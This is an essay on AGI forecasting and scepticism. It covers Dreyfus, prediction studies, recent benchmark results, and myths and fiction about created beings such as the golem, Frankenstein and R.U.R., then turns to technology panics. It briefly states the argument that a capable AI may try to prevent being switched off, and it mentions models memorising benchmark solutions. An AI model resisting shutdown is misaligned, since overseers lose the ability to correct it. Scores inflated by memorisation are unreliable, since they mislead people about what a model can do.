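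Dreyfus also made his own predictions about what computers could do. He thought human intelligence relied on abilities that digital computers lack, such as keeping countless facts at the edge of awareness without listing them, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He expected computers to do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks like checkers and elementary logic. He thought they would make only a little progress in chess, go and advanced mathematics without human help. For everyday language, riddles and recognizing distorted patterns, he listed the kind of program available as "None". He concluded that the boundary "is near", and that machines able to cope with everyday life would have to be non-digital.

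He gave no date, but he was clear about what digital computers couldn't do, and most of those predictions can now be checked. Computers now translate ordinary prose, recognise faces in bad photographs, and beat every human at chess and go. His argument about chess shows where he went wrong. To judge a position, a program needs a definition of "danger", but whether a piece is in danger depends on things like a possible forced mate, which depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He reasoned that the programmer must either settle for crude definitions, and the machine will play crudely, or refine them until the program goes round in a loop. He underestimated what a machine could do with fixed definitions. Deep Blue used fixed scoring rules and evaluated around 200 million positions a second.

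People also often treat Dreyfus's 1967 loss to Mac Hack, a chess program written mainly by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, as his refutation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, it was the first program to compete in human tournaments and receive a rating. But in 1965 Dreyfus had said only that no program could *yet* play even amateur chess, not that no computer would ever beat him. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur. The game shows how quickly his description went out of date. Deep Blue refuted the stronger claim, that the programs of 1965 were already close to a fundamental limit.

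His diagnosis has held up better. He said that people learn everyday skills from examples and use them without consulting rules, and that programmers would never manage to write the rules out. Today's AI systems also learn from examples. Dreyfus quoted a suggestion by the mathematician Claude Shannon that a better computer might have components with no simple, easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network, but neural networks run on digital chips. Dreyfus mistook the failure of a method for a limit of the digital computer, and sceptics of language models could make the same mistake.

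### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Dreyfus and Simon are only two people, but Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year given 50% probability. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement.

The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about why forecasters do badly. The first was that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the theory. The second theory, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%)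 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data never sorted people into experts and non-experts. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded *how* someone reached a prediction. One of its labels, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the criticism and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

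Armstrong then redid part of the analysis with more sensible groups, and Grace published the results. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Only 8% of the AGI researchers' predictions were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% for the others. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ. People who think AGI is close are presumably more likely to work on it, so their optimism isn't independent evidence that it is close.

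AI Impacts, a research project that Grace worked on, judged AI predictions less harshly than the original study did. It considers them less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but still potentially informative. It also considers them biased towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become experts and to get their predictions published. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them seem to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The database appears to count his whole survey as a single prediction.

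We also can't tell from the study whether sceptics forecast better than enthusiasts, because it covers only people who gave a date and so leaves out anyone who said "never". If AGI arrives in 2040, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, just as it would if AGI never arrived. The long list of failed forecasts that sceptics like to cite is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it is about equally probable whether AGI arrives late or never.

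Armstrong and Sotala usefully distinguish "grind" from "insight". People are fairly good at estimating how long grind, or a lot of hard work, will take. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because they can't tell when the necessary insight will come. Many sceptics say that AGI needs a new idea. If they're right, we can't say when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't follow that it is far away.

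### Two benchmarks that rose sharply

Current scepticism often rests on the claim that AI systems can only do things that resemble their training data. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this claim because it puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Humans can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

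That spring, the evidence supported the claim that AI systems couldn't handle unfamiliar games, but by September it contradicted that claim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 99.9% on a different harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

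OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the official harness discarded this reasoning after each action, and that ARC Prize defended a standard set-up as fairer to every company. News outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same mistake, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

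Which score to use depends on the prediction. Measuring progress requires a fixed harness. But if someone claims that *no* system made by current methods can do these tasks, success with the best set-up is a fair counterexample, because the harness is part of the system.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, rose just as steeply. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

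The earlier and later scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The early models may have done better than their scores suggested. But even if 42% of Tier 4 was faulty too, and the best model of 2025 had solved every faulty problem without getting credit, its true score would still have been under 50%. OpenAI also helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which is another reason for caution. Even so, a model with a score as high as the later one must have solved nearly all of the problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

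These results refute specific predictions about unfamiliar games and hard mathematics, but they don't show that AGI exists. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, says that Astra has effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". The foundation also said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and The Next Web quotes the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That seems right, because a game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and a mathematics problem has an answer that someone can check, while much of a lawyer's or manager's work has neither.

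### When the benchmark is faulty

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith challenge the evidence from benchmarks by listing several ways a score can mislead. The questions may have leaked into the training data. When researchers hid wrong answer options in multiple-choice tests, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless the tests were in their training data. Companies have also tested many private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best.

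Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which top systems scored around 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 of the problems and found material flaws in 59.4%, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

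The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the auditors chose problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. This selection raises the share of faulty problems, because a good model would keep failing those. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the full 500. A test that rejects correct solutions also understates a model's ability, so it doesn't help the sceptic. The evidence of memorisation does, because memorisation makes a model look better than it is.

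Landgrebe and Smith also discuss SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose designers tried to prevent this kind of leakage. They report that leading models scored about 23% on it at release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though they grant that harder tasks explain some of the gap. The 23% figure was out of date by October 2026. OpenAI reports a score of 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro eight months after its release, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

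If we treat both scores as results on the same tasks, we can still use them to compare the models. Out of every 100 tasks, 70 are sound and 30 are broken. The newer model passed 80. At most 30 of those were broken, so it passed at least 50 of the sound tasks, or about 71%. The model at launch passed 23 tasks in all, so it passed at most 23 of the sound ones, or about 33%. The newer model's success rate on sound tasks was therefore more than double the launch model's, even if it passed every broken task and the launch model passed none.

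Only 70 tasks were sound, so the newer model must also have passed at least 10 of the broken ones. Some of the broken tests may accept bad solutions. Or the model may have memorized the official solutions, since the tasks are public, in which case it may also have memorized some solutions to the sound tasks.

It is reasonable to conclude that AI systems probably got much better at this kind of programming in eight months, but not that they do 80% of a programmer's work. A sceptic may distrust the 80.3% and ask for a new private set of tasks with the same harness, but can't keep using 23% as a measure of what the models can do. Landgrebe and Smith concede in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review what they produce.

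### LeCun's and Marcus's doubts

Some sceptics accept that the scores are rising but still doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has argued for years that text captures little of the world, and that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest models get from text. He also thinks that an intelligent system needs a model of the world that predicts the effects of actions, so that it can plan, and that learning to predict the next word is a poor way to acquire such a model.

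LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 5,000 words has less than 1%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a system can't notice and repair its mistakes. If that were true, models could hardly get nearly full marks on FrontierMath, whose problems need long chains of reasoning.

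LeCun's point about world models is harder to settle. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, representing how each game worked as logical rules in a shorthand it invented. This is evidence that a system of this general kind can model a small world. LeCun can reply that the physical world is vastly more complicated, and he may be right. But if AGI means the ability to do intellectual work, a machine might qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

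Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has worried about generalisation since the 1990s. In one of his early experiments, he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When given odd numbers, it still tended to put a 0 at the end. A person would have seen at once that the rule was to copy everything. Marcus thinks that today's models have a similar weakness on a much larger scale, which would explain why they can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks easier. He wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he disputes the claim that Astra is AGI.

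ARC Prize's observations of Astra give Marcus some evidence for his long-held view that good reasoning needs symbols. They also count somewhat against him, because Astra seems to have come up with the symbols without programmers building them in.

Unlike most sceptics, Marcus has stated some of his doubts as predictions that we can check. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI could do by 2029. The five tasks were to follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus would lose if AI managed any three. Musk didn't take the bet, but we can still use its deadline and criteria to test Marcus's prediction.

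Neither LeCun nor Marcus says that AGI is impossible. LeCun works on a different kind of AI that he hopes will lead to AGI, and Marcus recommends another. Anyone who cites them to argue that AGI will never be built has misread them.

### What a panel of experts expects

When experts disagree this much, it helps to ask many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same kinds of questions. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

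The definition requires a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in *every* occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. Many people would call a machine AGI if it could do all of these jobs as well as an average worker, but that machine would not count here, so the panel's dates are later than they would be for a looser definition.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it isn't the year by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The 20% left over from the 80% chance of AGI this century covers AGI arriving after 2100, the panel being unable to agree that it has arrived, and nobody ever building it, either because it is too hard or because people prevent it, perhaps starting with pauses like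 those AI companies have already made. So the median expert's probability for "never" is at most 20%, and presumably a good deal less.

There are reasons to be cautious about these forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. The institute also had to revise an earlier report after critics found an error in how it handled a question asking panellists to predict other people's judgements. The AGI question depends on other people's judgements too. Both experts and superforecasters were far too sceptical about AI's prospects at the Mathematical Olympiad.

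The panel's accuracy can be checked before 2050, because the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

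## Judging what stories about created beings can show

The refusal argument starts from the claim that humans are naturally averse to artificial minds. Its proponents often point to old stories in which someone creates a being and comes to regret it. But the stories differ in what the being does, who is to blame for the harm, and when the frightening version appeared, so they are best considered one at a time.

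### Greek and medieval stories

*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), a short history of imagined machines, begins with Homer's *Iliad*, from the eighth century BC. In the poem, Hephaestus, the disabled god of metalworking, has made golden handmaidens who can think and speak, and who help him in his forge without giving him any trouble. Talos, a bronze giant in the *Argonautica* (third century BC), guards Crete by patrolling its coast and throwing boulders at ships. He threatens the Argonauts, who are trying to land, but not the Cretans he protects. He dies after the sorceress Medea bewitches him.

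Pandora does far more harm. In the poet Hesiod's version, from about 700 BC, Zeus wants revenge on mankind for the theft of fire, so he orders Hephaestus to mould a woman out of earth and water. She opens a jar and lets out sickness and toil. Frightening created beings are not a modern invention, since Pandora is about as old as the handmaidens. But she doesn't rebel against her maker. Zeus intends the harm, and laughs as he gives the order. Epimetheus shares the blame because he takes her in, though his brother Prometheus had warned him not to accept gifts from Zeus. Hesiod's complaint is about the gods and about women.

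Nobody comes to harm in Ovid's telling of the Pygmalion story (around AD 8). A sculptor falls in love with his ivory statue, Venus brings her to life, and they marry and have a child. E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816) is the frightening version of this plot. A young man falls in love with a woman called Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton, and goes mad and kills himself. The men who passed her off as human are largely to blame, since Olimpia hardly does anything.

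Medieval legend credited several great scholars, including Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus, with making a bronze head that could answer any question. Cave and Dihal note that these stories end with the head's destruction, sometimes by people who mistrust it, and read them as warnings against claiming a power that belongs to God. In the best-known story about Bacon, though, the head does nothing wrong. It speaks while he is asleep, the servant on watch doesn't think its words are worth waking him for, and it breaks before he can ask it anything. Cave and Dihal add that Western Europe had lost the skill of making automata, which the Byzantine Empire and the Arab world preserved, and that Europeans distrusted such machines partly because they associated them with an "infidel" East.

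One later story fits the idea of instinctive aversion better than any of these. After the philosopher René Descartes died in 1650, people began to say that he had travelled by ship with a clockwork copy of his dead daughter. When the sailors forced open its box, the figure sat up, and they threw it overboard in horror, although it had hurt nobody and they had no argument against it. Cave and Dihal think the story is probably untrue. The sailors are also reacting to a doll that looks like a child, which is closer to the uncanny valley than to opposition to artificial minds.

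### The golem

Gelbin (2021) shows in *The Golem* that much of the familiar story of the golem, a man of clay in Jewish legend, is more recent than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that the fear is ancient. In the Middle Ages, Jewish mystics in the German-speaking lands used the word for a silent man whom a sage forms from clay and brings to life with a Hebrew incantation. They believed that this secret ritual, which had no practical purpose, would teach the sage how God creates.

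Some medieval writers did worry about golems, but for religious reasons. In one early thirteenth-century story, an artificial man persuades his makers to give up making artificial men. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the words "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scrapes off a letter with a knife, so that the words become "God is dead". He explains that people will now worship his makers instead of God, and tells them how to turn him back into dust, which they do.

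The violent golem appears in 1674, in a letter by the Christian poet Christoph Arnold that the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil published. Arnold claimed that Jews customarily made golems to help with housework. Each golem wore an amulet with the Hebrew word *emet* (truth) and grew a little every day until its makers became afraid of it. They would then remove the first letter, leaving *met* (death). A Polish rabbi called Elias let his golem grow so tall that he could no longer easily reach the amulet, and when he tried to put the golem to rest, it fell and crushed him. This golem doesn't rebel either; it kills the rabbi because he waited too long to stop it. Rabbi Jacob Emden told a milder version in the early eighteenth century, in which the golem only slaps its maker.

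German Romantic writers then reworked the golem story. Jakob Grimm republished Arnold's tale in 1808. Four years later Achim von Arnim, whose hostility to Jews is well documented, wrote a novella that portrays a female golem and her Jewish creator as equally greedy and deceitful. Gelbin argues that the Romantics used the golem to project onto Jews their own unease about what industry was doing to human beings.

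The famous version set in Prague, with Rabbi Löw as the maker, dates only from the 1830s. Young Jewish reformers wrote these tales, in which the golem does chores until it gets out of control. One of them, Leopold Weisel, described the rabbi as "a skilled mechanic" and let him escape unharmed. Yudl Rosenberg (1908) and Chaim Bloch (1920) published their own fiction about the Prague golem as if it came from old Yiddish folktales. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the story about the Polish rabbi was just as popular in the nineteenth century, until the Prague version displaced it around 1900.

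The threatening golem is therefore only partly a modern addition. Arnold's letter is more than a century older than the Romantics, and Emden was a rabbi, so the idea of a dangerous golem didn't appeal only to Christians. Much of the fear in Arnold's and Arnim's versions was also fear of Jews, just as part of the medieval suspicion of automata was suspicion of foreigners. Counting all of this fear and suspicion as fear of artificial beings would be a mistake.

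Some people who believed that golems were real responded to them quite calmly. *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents* (LaGrandeur, 2014) discusses how scholars defined the status of the golem and the homunculus, a little man supposedly made by alchemy, when many people thought someone had already made them. Emden's father, also a rabbi, considered whether a golem could count as one of the ten men required for public prayer and decided that it couldn't.

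### *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, finds it hideous and runs away. The creature learns to speak and read, and secretly helps a poor family, but they beat him and flee when he shows himself. He later murders Victor's young brother, his best friend and his bride. He tells Victor, "Misery made me a fiend." The creature is guilty of the murders, but Victor abandoned him, and the people who saw him treated him as a monster.

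Shelley does imagine the immediate and nearly universal aversion that the refusal argument depends on. But the one person who talks to the creature kindly is a blind old man, so the aversion is to the creature's appearance. The aversion also comes before the creature's violence and helps cause it. The popular idea of a mindless monster comes more from the theatre than from the novel. An 1823 stage version made the creature mute, so he could no longer put his case against Victor.

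*Frankenstein* also includes a decision not to build. The creature asks for a companion, and Victor agrees and starts work. Then he reflects that the pair might have children who would threaten humanity, and he tears the unfinished body apart. He reaches this decision by reasoning, after he has already made the first creature.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot", has the plot that most people now have in mind. A company makes artificial workers as slave labour, the workers revolt and kill their masters, and the last surviving human proclaims them the rulers of the world. Čapek called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production". He blamed the people who thought they were in charge of the industry. In an interview that Gelbin quotes, he said that "Robots must be produced" because they are a war industry. His characters can't stop making robots even when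 the danger is plain. If the play shows anything about the refusal argument, it counts against the assumption that fear leads to restraint.

*R.U.R.*, which is about a hundred years old, is the only one of these stories in which created beings rise up together against the human race. Cave and Dihal call this plot the most potent of our fears about AI, and writers have often returned to it, as in the *Terminator* films and *The Matrix*. Cave and Dihal say the Greek machines mostly expressed "straightforward hopes" for an obedient servant or a tireless soldier. They conclude that people want machines with greater abilities and lower status than their own, and that this makes the hopes liable to turn into fears.

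### Friendly robots, and Kaplan on Japan

Friendly artificial beings are easy to find too. Cave and Dihal contrast the rebels with C-3PO from *Star Wars* and David, the android child in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Jewish writers also reclaimed the golem. In 1965 Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, named a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute the "Golem of Rehovoth" and joked that the old mystics would have been glad to see their 22 Hebrew letters reduced to 0 and 1. Apprich notes in his *Introduction* to a book about intelligent machines that Scholem finished by asking the computer to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

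Japan is the usual example of a country without the fear. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura exhibited Gakutensoku, a giant mechanical man that could smile and write. The best-known robot in Japanese fiction, Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, is a heroic child. According to MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, he is registered as a resident of Niiza, near Tokyo.

Kaplan, a researcher at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, proposed an explanation in 2004. Blair's *Why are humans scared of robots?* quotes his summary. He argued that Westerners think of themselves by analogy with machines, so each new machine that does something human threatens their idea of what makes humans special, and both fascinates and frightens them. In Japan, "machines do not seem to affect human specificity", because the difference between natural and artificial matters less. Blair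 goes further and says that the Japanese are unafraid of more capable robots, which she attributes partly to Shinto and Buddhism.

Kaplan rightly called his article a "preliminary exploration". For the West, he surveyed the most important myths and novels about artificial beings, but for Japan he looked at several aspects of the culture in general, so he wasn't comparing the same kind of evidence. The religious explanation is doubtful as well. Masahiro Mori and Hiroshi Ishiguro, two of Japan's most famous roboticists, have both dismissed the supposed link with Shinto. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 335 people in Britain and Japan about humanoid robots for *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, and the Japanese were more likely than the British to say something negative.

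This makes it hard to use stories as evidence of human nature. If Kaplan is right, the fear depends on culture rather than on human nature. But if the Japanese are in fact as uneasy about robots as anyone else, a country's favourite stories are a poor guide to how its people feel.

### Cave and Dihal's survey of 300 works

Picking famous examples can only take us so far. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

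| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI will let us live much longer | Inhumanity: we will lose our identity |
| Ease: AI will free us from work | Obsolescence: we will become redundant |
| Gratification: AI will fulfil our desires | Alienation: we will become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI will give us power over others | Uprising: AI will turn against us |

They argue that control connects each hope to its fear. For example, a government that wants machines to give it power over its enemies has to keep control of the machines, or it will face an uprising.

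Only the last fear is the Frankenstein complex. The others don't require the machine to be hostile. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots look after people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do, and the story is horrifying because the robots work exactly as intended. Someone who fears losing a job to a machine, or fears that their daughter will prefer a chatbot to her friends, might want rules about how companies use AI without objecting to its existence. So even if all four fears were universal, they wouldn't amount to a single wish to prevent artificial minds.

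The survey can't show whether people fear AI more than they hope for it, because Cave and Dihal chose to arrange the material in pairs, which made the number of hopes and fears equal. They also warn that these perceptions may have little to do with the real technology but may still influence how people develop and regulate it.

### Why frightening stories are overrepresented

A story about an obedient robot still needs something to go wrong. Asimov set out to oppose the Frankenstein complex and gave his robots the Three Laws to keep them safe, yet in story after story the laws conflict or misfire. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls the laws a "storytelling device". We would therefore expect fiction about artificial minds to show them going wrong often, even if nobody had ever feared them.

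Stories about created beings that overthrow their makers can be compared with stories about children who overthrow their parents. No one concludes from the second kind that humans are by nature opposed to having children, even though Greek myth has many more sons who overthrow their fathers than machines that overthrow their makers. For example, Cronus castrates his father, Zeus overthrows Cronus, and Oedipus kills Laius.

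Choosing which stories to compare adds another bias. An article in Philosophy Now illustrates the difference between Japan and the West by comparing Astro Boy with the Terminator. It acknowledges that one is a cartoon mascot and the other comes from a horror film, but comparing Astro Boy with C-3PO would have shown much less difference. A scholarly collection can also be a narrow sample. *AI Narratives*, a review in Resenha Crítica of a book that Cave and Dihal edited with Sarah Dillon, notes that the editors specify an Anglophone focus. That is reasonable for one book, but a reader who generalised from it to humanity would be relying only on English-speaking writers.

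Turing warned against this kind of mistake in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought a few cases were a poor basis for generalising about human customs, and pointed out that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

### From stories to human nature

A likelihood ratio gives a rough measure of how strongly frightening stories about artificial beings support the claim that people have an inborn aversion to them. It is the probability of the stories if the claim is true divided by their probability if it is false. Suppose that a culture with the aversion has a 95% chance of producing such stories, and that a culture without it has an 80% chance, because its writers also need plots. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which would move someone who thought the aversion was as likely as not from 50% to about 54%. These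 numbers are made up, but the ratio will be close to 1 for anyone who agrees that writers would have produced such stories anyway.

Adding more stories doesn't strengthen the refusal argument much, because writers borrow from each other. Shelley subtitled her novel *The Modern Prometheus*, and Čapek connected his robots to the golem. Gelbin says scholars still argue about whether Shelley and Goethe borrowed from the golem tale or it borrowed from them. Ten stories that descend from one are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Frightening stories from societies that had no contact with each other would be better evidence for the argument.

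The defender could also reply that writers may invent whatever they like, but audiences decide which stories survive, and they have kept the robot revolt alive for a century. This is a fair point, and it suggests that people find a robot revolt easy to understand and enjoy being scared by it. But people who love shark films still swim in the sea, so enjoying a frightening story about something is weak evidence that people would reject it in real life.

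The stories may also have caused the fear. Syrdal and colleagues asked people where their impressions of humanoid robots came from, and 63% of the 303 people in their table named only fictional sources. If people fear robots because of films, the films aren't separate evidence that the fear already existed. The Royal Society, in a report based on four workshops about AI narratives, notes that the hopes and fears have developed along with the machines. This is compatible with a fixed human nature that responds to new objects, but it hardly suggests a single ancient fear. Experiments on people's reactions to machines are much better evidence about whether the fear is natural.

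### From stories to what people will build

These stories aren't evidence that people will create artificial minds and regret it, though reading them as forecasts would suggest that. Someone builds the being in nearly all of them because a story about a created being needs one, whether or not real people ever could or would build it.

The exceptions, stories in which people destroy or ban such creations, don't help the refusal argument much. Victor Frankenstein destroys his second creature, Butler's Erewhonians destroy their machines, and the people in *Dune* ban machines that think. In each case the author decided that the refusal would succeed. Shelley didn't have to explain how Victor would stop a rival laboratory in another country from finishing the work, which is the hardest thing for the refusal argument to explain.

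Stories can still affect what people do, as Cave and Dihal argue. A politician who has seen *The Terminator* may be more willing to vote for a ban. Stories can also encourage AI development, because engineers read science fiction. Beth Singler, an anthropologist quoted in the University of Cambridge's article, says that stories about AI directly influence researchers and their work. To find out which effect is larger, we would have to look at the laws that are passed and the work done in laboratories.

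### When a fear's origin is a reason to dismiss it

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same stories. They say the fear of AI is just an old myth, so we needn't worry. This is a debunking argument, and some debunking arguments are good.

Suppose a fisherman won't sail on a Friday because his grandfather told him it was unlucky. His grandfather would have said so whether or not Friday voyages were dangerous, so the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about Fridays. If the fisherman has no other reason, we can fairly call his belief unjustified. But if he has also noticed water coming into the boat, dismissing his fear because it came from his grandfather would commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin when there are other reasons to believe it.

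A debunking argument works when two conditions hold. The cause of the belief must have nothing to do with whether the belief is true, and there must be no independent reasons to hold it. Even then, the argument shows only that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false.

Whether the fear of AI passes this test depends on why a person holds it. Someone who is afraid of robots only because of *The Terminator* should give up that reason, since the film's makers weren't reporting on a real machine. But other people have arguments. One is that a capable system will usually achieve almost any goal better if it stays on, so it may try to prevent people from switching it off. That argument may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on a story, so comparing it to *Frankenstein* doesn't answer it. Oren Etzioni's remark that the fear of machine intelligence is a "Frankenstein complex" has this weakness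 if he offers it as a reply to people with arguments.

It makes little difference whether the fear is inborn. Many people are quick to fear snakes, probably because some snakes killed our ancestors, so an inborn fear can be sensible. No thinking machines existed while humans were evolving, so an inborn aversion to them could only be a side effect of something else, such as a wariness of strangers. Such an aversion is weak evidence that the machines are dangerous, but it is not evidence that they are safe. A fear's age doesn't discredit it either, since rivers still flood even though flood myths are older than the *Iliad*.

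### Technology panics

The best case for dismissal comes from the history of worries about new technology rather than from myth. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a pattern of worry that has recurred with novels, radio and smartphones. Hardly anyone worries about radio now, but in 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

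In Orben's account, people start to worry about a new technology's effects, usually on the young. Politicians take up the worry and turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because their earlier work was about a different technology, and good studies take years. Before they have settled anything, another technology arrives and people worry about that instead. Orben named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever.

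*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology reduces the belief that it corrupts young people. A debunking argument needs a cause of belief that is unrelated to whether the belief is true, and inexperience is such a cause, since a technology doesn't become more harmful to children because their grandparents never used it. If people's age and experience largely determine what they think of a technology, their opinions are better evidence of their background than of the technology's effects.

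Several authors have extended this pattern to AI. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change*, a medical editorial, says AI is following a similar path to writing, the Industrial Revolution and GPS. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which devices from early portable cameras to drones alarmed people, who then got used to them. It suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade in the same way. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from an American technology think tank, is much less cautious and refers to "generations of fear mongers".

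This history should make us suspicious of confident claims that chatbots are ruining children's minds. It is a much weaker reply to worries about AGI, because a list of technology panics leaves out the warnings that turned out to be right. People also warned about asbestos and leaded petrol, but we don't call those episodes panics, because the danger was real. To find out how often such worries are mistaken, we would need a list of all of them, made before anyone knew how they turned out.

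A worry can also fade because people acted on it. Portable cameras alarmed Americans in the 1880s, and in 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, responded with an article that helped create the modern law of privacy. People got used to cameras, but they also gained legal protection against some of what they had feared. Sometimes the worry was correct, but people decided that the technology was worth it. Socrates complained that writing would weaken our memories. He was probably right, since few people today can recite an epic poem, but not many would give up books to regain that ability.

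Orben argues that research comes too late and achieves too little. She does not side with the dismissers or claim that there is never anything to find. She told Future, an online magazine, that if scientists can foresee a panic five or ten years ahead, they should start collecting data now.

### The same move against sceptics and believers

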